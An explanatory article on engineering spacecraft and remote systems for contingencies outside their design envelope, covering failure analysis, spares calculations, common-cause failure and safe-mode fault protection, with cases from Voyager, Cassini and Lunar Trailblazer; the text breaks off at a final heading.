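# Designing autonomous spacecraft and remote systems for contingencies nobody provided for

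## The design envelope and what falls outside it

NASA built Voyager 1 to last five years, long enough to study Jupiter and Saturn up close, and launched it in September 1977 (NASA, *Voyager*). In November 2026, after more than 49 years, it reached one light-day from Earth, the distance that light or a radio signal travels in 24 hours (Taveau, 2026, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day From Earth*).

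NASA missions routinely run past their planned lifetimes, as Foust (2026) notes in *Light-day journey*, and Voyager 1 is an extreme case. Antarctic stations in winter and submarines on patrol face a similar problem over months instead of decades. They have only what their planners thought they would need, and nobody can resupply them.

The design envelope of a spacecraft or remote system is the range of conditions, component states and demands for which its engineers designed and tested it. They have reason to expect the system to work within this envelope, but nobody has checked whether it also works outside it. An unprovisioned contingency is an event for which the system lacks a necessary part, a prepared response or a measurement that would reveal it.

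### How engineers fix the envelope

Engineers define most of the envelope on paper, years before launch. In NASA's draft fault management handbook for flight systems (NASA, 2012), this work starts in the concept phase, when engineers decide which hardware, software, ground operations, mission phases and environment to cover, and how much risk to accept. They also size the fault-handling system to fit the available resources. Every later requirement should trace back to the concept document written in this phase. If a condition is left out of that document, no requirement will cover it, and engineers will have no clear reason to design or test for it.

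Engineers then compile a list of faults, usually by failure modes and effects analysis, the subject of Lindsey's (2024) *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, prepared for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They take the components one at a time, write down the ways each can fail, and trace how each failure affects the rest of the system. The list determines what "tolerating a failure" means. NASA defines failure tolerance as performing a function despite "any of a specified number of coincident, independent failure causes of specified types". A spacecraft that tolerates two failures in this sense can still be lost to a single common-cause failure (one event that disables several components meant to back each other up) or to a single failure of a kind that was never on the list.

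Tests provide evidence for part of what a design assumes on paper. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA laboratory that built the two Voyagers and still runs them, had one of them in a thermal vacuum chamber in April 1977, as a photograph in its *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) shows. A chamber can reproduce cold and vacuum, but not the 49 years that have passed since. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that tests of single subsystems also tend to miss failures that arise from complex interactions between subsystems. Testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions could expose these failures, but it generally costs too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability of failure.

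Stocks and procedures come last. Planners load propellant, fuel, food and spares for an expected duration plus some margin, and operators write contingency procedures for the faults they expect. Both therefore leave out whatever the list omits.

A spacecraft's real design envelope can also be wider than its official one. According to PBS's *Fantastic Voyage*, Voyager's engineers prepared the probes for a longer mission than Congress had funded. They removed flaws that would have limited the probes' lives, strengthened the sun sensors to work where the Sun is dim, and developed ways to save fuel. William Pickering, who then headed JPL, later admitted that the laboratory had done this without telling anyone. Some of Voyager's long life therefore came from margin built in beyond the official five years, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that machines can safely outlive their design.

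### What designers foresaw and what the system carries

Designers foresee some events and provide for them. For example, if Voyager's onboard computers detect a problem with the active group of thrusters, they switch to a backup group without waiting for instructions from Earth.

Designers foresee other events and accept the risk. For example, a project may record the risk of flying a probe with a single large antenna, then launch it because a second antenna would weigh too much. This is often reasonable, but people can start to treat the record of acceptance as proof of safety. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, objected that some organisations' definitions allowed engineers to label almost any odd behaviour "in family", meaning within past experience, once someone had accepted or waived it. The label applied whether or not the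 behaviour met the requirements, and often nobody had found the root cause or worked out how bad it could get.

Nobody foresaw the remaining events. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018), a NASA study of a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew works on the surface, separates these from faults in the "known" fault tree. Badger's category includes differences between the engineers' models and reality, so an unforeseen event can occur without anything breaking, for example when the surroundings aren't what the model assumed.

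Some of the worst accidents came from events that were neither clearly accepted nor clearly unforeseen. Benjamin and colleagues call a risk underappreciated when people know of it but misjudge its size, and they count both Space Shuttle disasters as examples. Before Challenger's loss in 1986, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings in the boosters could fail in the cold. Before Columbia's in 2003, they knew that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Past successes had made them overconfident, and they had not properly validated their damage models.

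In 1982 one contractor, relying on engineering judgement, put the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on a flight between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another, working more from failure data, estimated about 1 in 35. Analysts later took the risk model that NASA built after Columbia, with everything it had learned by then, and applied it to the Shuttle's earlier flights. The result for the first flight was about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed analysis would have predicted without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. They put the actual risk at about five times that prediction just before the Challenger flight, and about three times by the 87th flight. The factor of five doesn't carry over to a probe or a polar station, because the Shuttle flew short missions and one co-author supplied the "without the accidents" values himself. But the comparison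 does suggest that the risks missing from a careful analysis can outweigh those in it. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) now treats unknown and underappreciated risks under their own headings, with an appendix on the margins needed to cover them.

What people foresaw is a separate matter from what the system has aboard. A system can be short of what it needs in three ways:

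- It may have no part. A pump seizes, the crew knows the fault and knows the repair, and there is no second pump.
- It may have no prepared response. Badger gives the example of a self-test that returns an unexpected result, for which no specific recovery procedure may exist. The hardware needed for a recovery may be sitting there, without instructions for using it.
- It may have no measurement. A pipe corrodes from the inside at a point where there is no sensor, and every reading stays normal until the pipe gives way.

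Designers sometimes foresee a contingency and choose not to provide for it, as with the loss of a single antenna, but a fault they didn't foresee may be easy to fix with a part packed for another reason. The remedies also can't replace one another. Spare parts, for example, don't help with a leak that no sensor detects.

### Why long missions widen the gap

Wear is the obvious reason a spacecraft ends up outside its design envelope. Each Voyager draws its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts a year, according to JPL. That decline is predictable, but other kinds of ageing are less so, particularly in parts that nobody expected to be in use after half a century.

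Surroundings change too. NASA launched the Earth-observing satellite Terra in 1999 for a planned six-year mission and began shutting it down at the end of November 2026. Foust attributes the shutdown to ageing systems and a drifting orbit.

When a mission succeeds, its operators ask more of the spacecraft. After the Voyagers flew past Jupiter and Saturn, their team extended the mission from two planets to four and reprogrammed the spacecraft by radio to give them abilities they had lacked at launch. This also meant running old hardware in ways its builders had not tested.

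Meanwhile, the people who understood the design retire. Suzanne Dodd, Voyager's project manager, says in JPL's *NASA's Voyager Spacecraft Still Reaching for the Stars After 40 Years* that only someone with 1970s design experience can understand how the spacecraft operate and which updates they can take. She has also told NASA that young engineers work alongside some of the people who built the spacecraft, which helps for as long as the builders are around.

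Well-meant changes can also shift the envelope. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external tank, debris strikes on the orbiter rose unexpectedly. In the retrospective model, this increase raised the total probability of losing the crew by about 80%.

Experience counteracts this. Across 19 families of launch vehicles that first flew between 1957 and 1999, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% over the long run. The early rate depends on how one counts, but the improvement is large. But rocket builders improve by losing rockets and correcting the next ones. Designers have few copies to learn from when a probe is one of a pair, or when a station is in its first winter with a new power plant.

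### What spacecraft, winter stations and submarines share

Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, writes that most artificial intelligence research assumes conditions typical of Earth: plentiful data, accessible maintenance, fast communications and frequent human oversight. Systems in all three settings lack some of these. Nobody can resupply them for long periods, and outside help arrives slowly or not at all.

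Remote systems differ in whether they have a crew and what that crew can do. A deep-space probe has no crew and no way to replace a part, so the only help it can get is instructions and new software sent by radio. An Antarctic station in winter has a crew, tools and usually good communications, but darkness and cold can keep aircraft away for months. A submarine also has a crew and tools, and it can often surface or turn for home, but calling for help may give away its position. An uncrewed vehicle under an ice shelf has no clear way to the surface.

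A spacecraft's crew gathers data as well as making repairs. Badger reports that the crew of the International Space Station commonly does the sensing and sampling, while people on the ground do nearly all of the data analysis. When an avionics (onboard electronics) unit fails there, controllers first search its logs for a cause, then switch it off and on again. If that fails, they ask the crew to replace the unit or a component inside it. Without a crew, as on the Mars ship she studied, controllers lose that last step and many of the measurements. Success on a crewed station is therefore poor evidence of what an uncrewed spacecraft could manage.

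### Detecting, escalating and adapting

A remote system that has left its envelope has up to three things to do: detect the mismatch, escalate, and adapt.

Detection relies on monitors, which compare what the system observes with what it should observe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, sets out five things for designers to specify for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold that counts as a violation, the response and its deadline, and the authority who confirms or resolves the event. The deadline is needed because an alarm is useless if it arrives too late for safe intervention. The framework also covers slow decline, since repeated replanning or ever longer task times can mean that margins are shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure.

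Escalation means handing a decision to a higher authority, usually people at a distance, because the system cannot settle it alone. Adaptation means that the system changes its own plan, model or control law in response to new conditions. Adaptations range from a small correction to what NASA calls a goal change, in which the system replaces its current objective.

Developers seem to prefer involving a human operator when something goes wrong. In a survey of people who build autonomous systems, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), the most common ways of handling violations and errors were notifying an operator (30%) and handing over control to one (20%). Autonomous action (16%) and adapting the mission (14%) were less common. Only 34 people answered, so the ranking is a rough guide at best.

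Whether a system can escalate a problem to people depends on the time to criticality, which is the time from the first sign of the problem until it does serious harm if nobody acts. Suppose a signal takes time *d* to travel one way, the system waits a time *w* for its next contact, and people need a time *h* to diagnose the fault and choose a command. Help then arrives no sooner than 2*d* + *w* + *h* after the first sign. If the time to criticality is shorter, the system must cope alone until help can reach it. The one-way delays below come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and the round trips are double.

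| Location | One-way delay | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

At the Moon, the delay is small compared with the time people need to think. At Mars, it is too long for Earth to help with anything that becomes serious within minutes. The table also leaves out the two to three weeks around superior conjunction, when the Sun lies between the two planets and little or no communication gets through. Dodd told reporters that "we can't do anything fast" with Voyager 1.

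Badger's figures show that crewed spacecraft are far from coping with such delays. Drawing mostly on space station practice, her team estimated the current time to criticality at minutes for keeping the avionics in a steady state and seconds for faults that take effect at once. For the empty ship at Mars, they wanted months for both, and at least several hours for every subsystem, so that the crew on the surface would have a chance to reach the ship by radio. These figures are expert judgements and targets, not test results. Designers can lengthen the time by using sturdier materials and simpler interfaces, or by letting the system shut down a faulty subsystem to protect the rest, which is also the idea behind safe mode.

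Of the two NASA documents, Badger measures this time from the first sign of trouble and the handbook measures it from the failure itself, so they differ by however long the fault goes unnoticed. For the corroding pipe with no sensor, that could be nearly all the available time.

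## Calculating what to carry

A crew on the way to Mars can get advice from Earth but not spare parts. The International Space Station gets a supply ship every few months, and its crew can be home within hours. *Environmental Control and Life Support (ECLS) System Options for Mars Transit* (Bryant, Choate and Howard, 2023) lists NASA's planning assumptions for Mars: a crew of four, up to 1,200 days without resupply, and at least 300 days to get home after an abort. *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration* (Piontek, Owens and colleagues, 2024) notes that every crewed mission up to 2022 went less than 200 days without resupply.

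Planners judge a stock of spares by its probability of sufficiency, the chance that it will cover every failure during the mission. When Do, Ho and colleagues (2014) assessed Mars One, a private plan for a Mars settlement, they sized the spares for a probability above 0.99 of covering all repairs between supply missions.

### From a failure rate to a number of spares

Engineers first calculate the expected number of failures, μ, for a single type of part by multiplying its estimated failure rate by the number installed and the hours of operation. Station planners also apply a "k-factor" for failures that come from outside the part, such as crew mistakes and false alarms. Anderson, Harrington and colleagues revised these factors using the station's failure records.

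If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number *N* follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that *n* spares are enough is then

P(*N* ≤ *n*) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μⁿ/*n*!)

Suppose the planners expect two failures and pack five spares. The terms in brackets add up to 7.267, and multiplying by e⁻², or 0.1353, gives a 98.3% chance that the spares will be enough. If the planners packed only two spares, the expected number of failures, the chance would be 68%.

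This calculation treats the expected number of failures as known, but nobody can measure a failure rate directly. Engineers infer it from tests, similar parts and past failures, and for spacecraft they rarely have much data from any of these sources. The estimated rate may therefore be wrong (epistemic uncertainty), and even if it is right, the number of failures still varies by chance (aleatory uncertainty).

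To include the second kind, suppose the best estimate is still two failures, but the true expected number could be anything from near zero to several times that. An exponential distribution with a mean of two describes this. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over that distribution gives a chance of (2/3)^(*n*+1) of more than *n* failures. The chance of more than five failures is then (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, so the same five spares now suffice with a probability of only 91.2%. The planners need nine to get back to about 98%.

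| Spares carried | Enough if the expected number is exactly 2 | Enough if it is uncertain, with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 98.3% | 91.2% |
| 9 | 99.995% | 98.3% |

Uncertainty about the failure rate slightly raises the chance that two spares will be enough, because the true rate may well be low. But it makes it harder to reach the high probabilities that planners of crewed missions want, because those depend on the chance that the rate is much worse than expected.

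A spacecraft also has many types of part. If the crew needs all of them and the types fail independently, the chance that none runs out is the product of the chances for each type. With 100 types, each with a 98.3% chance of not running out, the combined chance is only about 19%. In a smaller example from Piontek and colleagues, five types at 99% each give about 95% together, so a 1-in-100 risk for each part becomes a 1-in-20 risk for the vehicle.

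To bring the chance of having enough spares of all 100 types back to about 98%, the planners would need eight of each type (800 in total) if the failure rates were known, and twenty of each (2,000 in total) if every rate were uncertain in the way described above. Only 200 failures are expected, so most of the spares would never be used, but nobody can know beforehand which ones. Real planners typically add one spare at a time, choosing whichever reduces the risk most per kilogram, so the numbers differ between types.

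### What the Mars studies found

In *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*, Owens and de Weck (2018) calculated how many spares a 1,200-day Mars mission would need for 50 types of life-support part. They modelled each uncertain failure rate with a gamma distribution. They ran the calculation once with the rates engineers had predicted before the parts went into service on the space station, and once with the rates as revised by February 2018.

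A probability of sufficiency of 0.995 required 14,335 kg of spares under the original predictions and 9,748 kg under the revised rates. The installed equipment weighs about 1,377 kg, so even the smaller stock is roughly seven times as heavy as the system it supports.

Of the 50 estimated failure rates, 25 had fallen, nine had risen and 16 had not changed, typically because the part had never failed and had not run long enough to justify an update. Overall, the parts had done better than predicted. But when Owens and de Weck used the revised rates to reassess the stocks of spares planned on the original ones, the chances of having enough were much lower than planned.

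| Planned probability of sufficiency | Probability with revised rates | Increase in the risk of running short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 10.9 times |
| 0.995 | 0.932 | 13.6 times |
| 0.999 | 0.984 | 15.9 times |

So the 14,335 kg stock was heavier than the 9,748 kg one because it had too many spares for parts that turned out to be durable, and riskier because it had too few for the nine that didn't. The estimated failure rate of the worst of the nine, a pump in the urine processor, is now nearly eight times the original. The first pump failed after about 12% of its predicted mean time between failures. Even if the prediction had been right, a failure that early would have had about a 15% chance of happening, so it was a reason to examine the pump more closely but didn't prove the estimate wrong.

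Engineers redesigned some parts along the way, so some of the change in the rates may reflect better parts rather than better knowledge, and the data don't separate the two effects. The "revised" probabilities are also only current best estimates.

These results bear on an older argument about how far to trust predictions. NASA Watch's *International Space Station Approaches for Ensuring Utilization through 2020* (2011) carried a US Government Accountability Office finding that NASA gave equal weight to manufacturers' predictions and actual performance. The auditors thought the method sound but warned that it could prove too conservative, since parts were failing less often than predicted. That worry is reasonable for average stocks, but for a ship that needs every critical part, the average matters less than the few parts that are much less reliable than expected.

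Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues, in *The Threat of Uncertainty*, found the same asymmetry in a wider set of critical station parts. Among those whose estimates NASA had revised, about 85% turned out more reliable than predicted and 15% less. About 3% were failing at least four times as often as predicted. (In the MIT sample, nine of the 34 revised estimates had got worse, or 26%, so the split depends on which parts one counts.)

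They then used this spread of errors to simulate an 1,100-day Mars mission thousands of times, drawing new failure rates for the parts each time. When they treated the rates as known, 5,984 kg of spares gave a reliability of 0.99. With uncertain rates, the same stock gave a reliability of at least 0.92 in 95% of the draws if the station's experience up to 2028 carried over fully to the new ship, and at least 0.63 if none of it did. To reach 0.99 with 95% confidence, the mission needed over 12,000 kg of spares in the first case and over 17,000 kg in the second.

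As the required confidence in a stock of spares rises, each further increase adds more mass. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Mission Supportability Assessment*, Owens, de Weck and colleagues (2017) set a target probability of 0.99 that the life-support spares would be sufficient. They found that raising confidence in meeting that target from 70% to 80% took another 547 kg of spares, and going from 80% to 90% took 921 kg more. A stock sized as if the failure rates were known met its target with less than 10% confidence.

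Running the equipment for longer before departure would help, but it is slow. Stromgren and colleagues estimate that a part must run for about three times its mean time between failures before engineers can be 95% confident in that figure. By June 2016, only about 16% of the critical station parts they studied had run for even one mean time between failures. Owens and colleagues point out that redesigning a part to make it more reliable can also discard some of what engineers have learned about it. A familiar part with a mediocre record may therefore need fewer spares than a more reliable part with no record.

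Engineers are unlikely to make parts so reliable that a crew needs hardly any spares. Owens and de Weck, in *Limitations of Reliability for Long-Endurance Human Spaceflight*, calculated that a single unit with no spare would need a mean time between failures of more than 3,000 years to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in 1,100 days. With one spare, the requirement drops to about 66 years, and with four spares, to just over four years. For a whole Mars habitat, doubling every part's mean time between failures still left 76% of the original mass of spares for random failures, and a tenfold increase left just under 45%. The typical improvement in the military reliability programmes they cite was a factor of about 3.7.

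### Alternatives to specific spares

In these studies, the crew carries most of the mass because no one knows which part will fail. If one item can cover several possible failures, the crew can carry less mass.

The simplest way to do this is to use the same part in several places. Suppose there are ten types of part, with two failures expected of each. If the failure rates are known, seven spares of each type, 70 in all, give about a 98.9% chance that none runs out. If a single design could fill all ten roles, 30 spares would give 98.7%, because unusually many failures in one role tend to be offset by unusually few in another. But some parts can't share a design, as with a pump and a filter, and a part designed for ten jobs may be heavier than most of them require.

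Repairing at a lower level means replacing the failed component instead of the whole module around it. Station designers chose large replaceable modules to save crew time, so astronauts discard working components along with the broken one. Smaller spares weigh less and cover the same failures, but the crew needs tools and skill to find the faulty component and time to replace it.

Onboard manufacture goes further, because the crew can decide what to make from raw material after something breaks. The *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023) describes making and recycling items on demand as key to long human missions beyond low Earth orbit. In *Systems Analysis of In-Space Manufacturing Applications for the International Space Station*, Owens and de Weck estimated what it might save on an 1,100-day Mars mission. They assumed the crew could make about a third of the items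 on the equipment list, mostly fluid-carrying ones such as valves, fans and tanks, and set the median risk of running out of spares at 1 in 1,000.

| Method | Mass of spares and raw material | Extra mass for each tenfold cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spares | 17,232 kg | 4,124 kg |
| Onboard manufacture | 12,323 kg | 2,900 kg |
| Manufacture with recycling | 11,254 kg | 2,681 kg |

The saving of 4,909 kg from manufacture leaves out the mass of the machine, its supporting equipment and its own spares, so all of these have to fit within it. The calculation also assumes that one raw material suits every part and, in the recycling case, that the crew can reuse it ten times. Owens and de Weck do not claim that such a system can be built; only the printing of plastic parts had been demonstrated on the station. If the machine broke down, the crew would lose spares cover for a third of the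 equipment list at once.

A crew that can manufacture parts, rather than relying only on packed spares, might be able to make something nobody thought to bring. It could print a modified valve, or a plastic stopgap that holds while people on Earth design something better. It would still need the right material and a machine precise enough for the job.

Functional redundancy means having a second, different way to do the same job. Life support is the clearest example, because a ship can recycle its air and water or carry more of both. *Integrated Trajectory, Habitat, and Logistics Analysis and Trade Study* treats this choice as part of planning the whole mission, because the mass of supplies, recyclers and spares also affects how much propellant the ship needs. Stromgren and colleagues argue that once a recycler needs more than a certain mass of spares, it makes more sense to carry supplies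 instead. Stored water is heavy, but it has no pump to seize, and it can replace a recycler's output whatever caused the failure.

General margin is a reserve with no particular failure assigned to it, such as spare power, extra water or unscheduled crew time. On the station, the urine processor's distillation unit failed because astronauts' urine contained far more calcium than the designers had expected, a result of bone loss in weightlessness. Operators then had to recover a smaller share of the water. A Mars crew with spare water could also accept lower recovery, even if nobody had foreseen the calcium problem. Piontek and colleagues recommend a similar reserve in the crew's timetable, so that repairs don't displace the mission's main work.

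It is hard to decide how much general margin to carry. A planner can calculate how much another pump would reduce risk, but there is no failure rate for events nobody has thought of. Margin is therefore easy to cut when a ship is overweight, although it may be the only thing aboard that helps with an unforeseen problem. It also has limits, since extra water will not replace a broken valve.

### When backups fail together

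Redundancy looks powerful when failures are independent. If a pump has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing both it and an identical backup is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With a third pump, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million.

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables every pump at once. The 10% is only for illustration, but reliability engineers often model common-cause failure this way and call the shared fraction beta. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.1%, and the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third pump only lowers the chance of losing them all to about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the figure for three independent pumps. Adding more identical pumps would make almost no difference.

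A spare can share the installed part's weakness too. In the station's carbon dioxide remover, dust from the absorbent pellets damaged valves, and a replacement valve would be exposed to the same dust. Several of the urine pumps failed because of mistakes in manufacture and assembly, including too little lubricant and a misreading of the design drawings. The same can happen with electronics. In *Risk Assessment of a Known Capacitor Defect in the Artemis II Orion*, Brehm and Sturgis trace a 2024 failure of the station's toilet to a capacitor whose layers had separated because of a manufacturing flaw, and assess the risk from the defect in the life-support motor controllers on Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis II mission.

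The uncertain-rate model captures part of this problem. It gives the installed part and all its spares the same unknown failure rate, so a poor design affects every copy. That is why the figure for five spares fell from 98.3% to 91.2% in the earlier example. But the model treats different types of part as independent, so it leaves out events such as a fire that destroys the main and reserve generators together, as happened at the Soviet Antarctic station Vostok in 1982.

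Designers can protect against common causes of failure by giving the backup a different design, manufacturer, room or power source. This conflicts with the case for common parts. Using one valve design in ten places reduces the number of spares needed, but any flaw in that design is then present in all ten. The calculation for 30 shared spares included the saving but not the risk of a shared flaw, so on its own it overstates the benefit of common parts.

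### Failures missing from the parts list

Planners can calculate how much extra mass a mission must carry because of the uncertainties they know about. They can estimate how much mass another step in confidence would add, or how much a longer test might save. These comparisons are more reliable than the totals, which depend on the parts, risk target and mission length that each study assumed.

The calculation can't account for a failure that isn't on the list. The overall probability is a product with one factor for each listed part, so leaving a failure out has the same effect as giving it a factor of exactly 1, which treats it as impossible. Owens and de Weck say in their manufacturing study that the masses they calculate cover only anticipated failures, and that planners should expect unanticipated ones to keep appearing, as they have on the station after years of operation.

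This limits how much adding spares can reduce the total risk. In that study, reducing the risk of running short from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 took another 4,124 kg of ordinary spares. If events outside the list carried a separate 1-in-100 chance of losing the crew, and every shortage were fatal, the extra spares would lower the total risk only from about 1.1% to 1.01%.

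## How a remote system stops and asks for help

A failure that nobody anticipated may still show up as a low voltage or a high temperature. Fault protection, the onboard hardware and software that detects faults and responds without waiting for people, works from readings like these. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide based on missions from Voyager to Cassini, says the usual aim is to put the spacecraft in a safe state where it can receive commands, and keep it there for about two weeks. Engineers leave diagnosis to people on the ground, and automate a response only if those people couldn't practically make it themselves or if it has to happen within those two weeks.

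### From a limit check to safe mode

The process starts with a limit check. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how a monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a threshold that engineers set in advance. A single reading beyond the threshold may be noise, so many monitors count consecutive bad readings and request a response only when the count reaches a set number. If noise corrupts 1 reading in 100 at random, the chance of three bad readings in a row is one in a million.

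Checking that a fault persists before responding to it delays the response. JPL's Cassini spacecraft, which reached Saturn in 2004, had 192 power switches that cosmic rays could trip. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes software that engineers added to handle these trips. It checked one switch a second and responded only after finding the same switch tripped on three passes in a row. Each pass took 192 seconds, so a response came about 6 to 10 minutes after the trip.

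If a fault affects only one subsystem, that subsystem tries to correct it, for example by restarting a unit. If this fails, the software may switch to a backup. JPL wants responses to run in order of increasing severity. It also asks for two independent detections wherever a false alarm could trigger a drastic response, such as an irreversible hardware switch. In September 2007, a cosmic ray turned off one of Cassini's radio amplifiers. The onboard software ran its amplifier response three times and switched to the backup amplifier, and the spacecraft entered safe mode.

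Safe mode cancels the commands that are running, turns off nonessential equipment, and rotates the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps its power and temperature stable. It usually also switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less accurate pointing but carries much less data. JPL gives first priority to keeping the hardware safe, then to receiving commands, then to sending data. The spacecraft then waits for instructions from the ground. It doesn't restart the cancelled commands by itself, which is sensible because they may have caused the problem.

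A sudden loss of power needs separate protection because it would also shut down the computer that runs safe mode. On Cassini, the power system would isolate all three generators, switch off non-essential equipment and restart the essential equipment. The main computer could then reconnect the working generators and enter safe mode.

Safe mode can work before anyone knows the cause of a fault. Cassini entered it six times between 1998 and 2010, because of two cosmic rays, two mistakes in command sequences, a misaligned backup star tracker and an oversensitive attitude-control setting. According to Morgan, engineers couldn't have modelled the star-tracker problem in their test facility and could have found the oversensitive setting only in flight. The spacecraft recovered each time. None of the six faults was a major hardware failure, so they are weak evidence of how well safe mode copes with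 permanent damage.

### When the radio goes quiet

Safe mode is of little use if commands can't reach the spacecraft. A command-loss timer guards against this. On Cassini, it counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for engineers to make contact. It then swapped radio units and antennas in stages, pausing five to seven hours after each stage so that engineers could try the new arrangement. After nearly six days, it switched to the backup computer and started again.

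Most fault responses stop after a set number of attempts so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever, but the command-loss response continues until a command arrives. Because its timer detects only silence, it can help with faults that nobody listed, but it can't distinguish a broken receiver from a broken antenna on Earth.

Beacon signals address the opposite problem, when a spacecraft needs help and nobody is listening. Morgan notes that continuous monitoring through NASA's large antennas would cost too much. Instead, a spacecraft can transmit one of a few simple tones, with meanings such as "all is well" or "contact me soon". A tone carries almost no data, so a smaller antenna can pick it up. NASA's New Horizons probe used a beacon while hibernating on its way to Pluto.

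If operators make contact only once a week, a fault goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. A daily beacon, a tone that indicates the spacecraft's condition, would reduce this to 12 hours. But the tone depends on the onboard monitors, so the spacecraft will keep sending the "all is well" tone if none of them detects the fault.

### Events that safe mode must not interrupt

Stopping works only if there is a stable state to stop in. During orbit insertion, a spacecraft must fire its engine at the right time and for long enough, or it will fly past the planet. A lander falling through an atmosphere can't pause either. A Mars landing takes about seven minutes, which is usually less than a signal's round trip to Earth.

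JPL therefore ranks finishing a critical event above the safety of the spacecraft. Engineers can disable some fault responses during the event. If a fault interrupts the critical commands, the computer resumes them once the response finishes.

Without safe mode to fall back on, the spacecraft needs a prepared response for each fault, and engineers have to decide which faults to prepare for. Before Cassini's launch, they judged that it could do without its tank overpressure protection during orbit insertion, because they thought overpressure extremely unlikely. They had also waived protection against a regulator failure because they thought it too unlikely. One month after launch, that regulator leaked at 1,700 cubic centimetres a minute, a thousand times the worst rate they had expected from tests.

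Engineers couldn't repair the regulator, but they had more than six years before the spacecraft reached Saturn. They changed the plan so that a helium valve would open only 70 seconds before the orbit insertion burn. They also added responses for a stuck valve or a failed regulator, using spare slots that the designers had left in the fault protection software for such additions. The burn went without a fault in July 2004. If the leak had first appeared during the burn, the engineers would have had no time to make these changes.

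### Listing faults and assuming one at a time

Besides going through the components one by one, engineers can build a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome, such as a loss of power, and works back through the events that could cause it. The Aerospace Corporation (2009) also lists a method that starts from the functions a system must perform.

A current example is HelioSwarm, a NASA mission planned for 2029, in which a hub and eight smaller satellites will study the solar wind. In August 2026, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* described how a contractor, Qualtech Systems, built fault analysis into the design. Projects often add fault management only after designing a system for normal operation. Qualtech's engineers instead modelled the satellites' subsystems and requirements, then translated the result into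 a model of how failures arise and spread. Their software used this second model to generate failure lists and fault trees, and to suggest where to place sensors.

This could reveal a fault that no sensor would detect while engineers still have time to add a sensor. But the demonstration used early design information, and NASA gives no comparison with lists compiled by hand. The software also can't trace a failure whose cause is missing from the model.

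HelioSwarm's planners partly avoid this problem by preparing for the consequences of failures instead of their causes. In *Active Swarm Resiliency in the HelioSwarm Mission*, Joyner and Plice (2023) treat each small satellite as either working or failed, whatever the reason. They count the hub's instruments as a ninth unit, which gives nine possible single failures and 72 possible sequences of two failures. Their software calculates in advance how much useful data the mission could still collect if operators moved a surviving satellite to a different path.

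Operators make the final decision, and they have time to make it because the whole response to a first failure typically takes about six weeks. The plan covers a satellite that stops working for an unforeseen reason, but not one that slowly drifts out of position. If the entire hub fails, the mission ends.

Engineers traditionally design fault protection to tolerate only one fault, according to Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*. At a minimum, JPL assumes that a second fault won't occur until the response to the first has finished. Morgan adds that the design treats further alarms during that response as symptoms of the first fault.

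A list of 200 faults contains 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three, far too many to test individually. If faults are rare and independent, two are also unlikely to occur within a few hours of each other.

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon, suffered several faults within a day of its launch in February 2025. According to NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), an overvoltage threshold was too low, so fault protection responded four times to a problem that didn't exist. Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold before responding can't correct this kind of error, because normal readings will keep exceeding a threshold that is too low. A software bug also let the safe-mode commands keep running when the overvoltage response should have stopped them, and the two sets of commands conflicted.

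A sign error caused safe mode to point the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, and engineers never regained contact with the $72 million spacecraft (NPR, 2026). The review board concluded that the spacecraft could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time, but not from all of them together.

The faults weren't independent, because they all lay in software, settings and command sequences that a project short of time and money had not fully tested. A power specialist had found the correct overvoltage limit before launch, but it never reached the flight software. The team also hadn't tested the panel pointing from end to end with the final software. JPL's guide doesn't usually require fault protection to cover design errors like these, but it does require that a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft.

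### Waiting or acting

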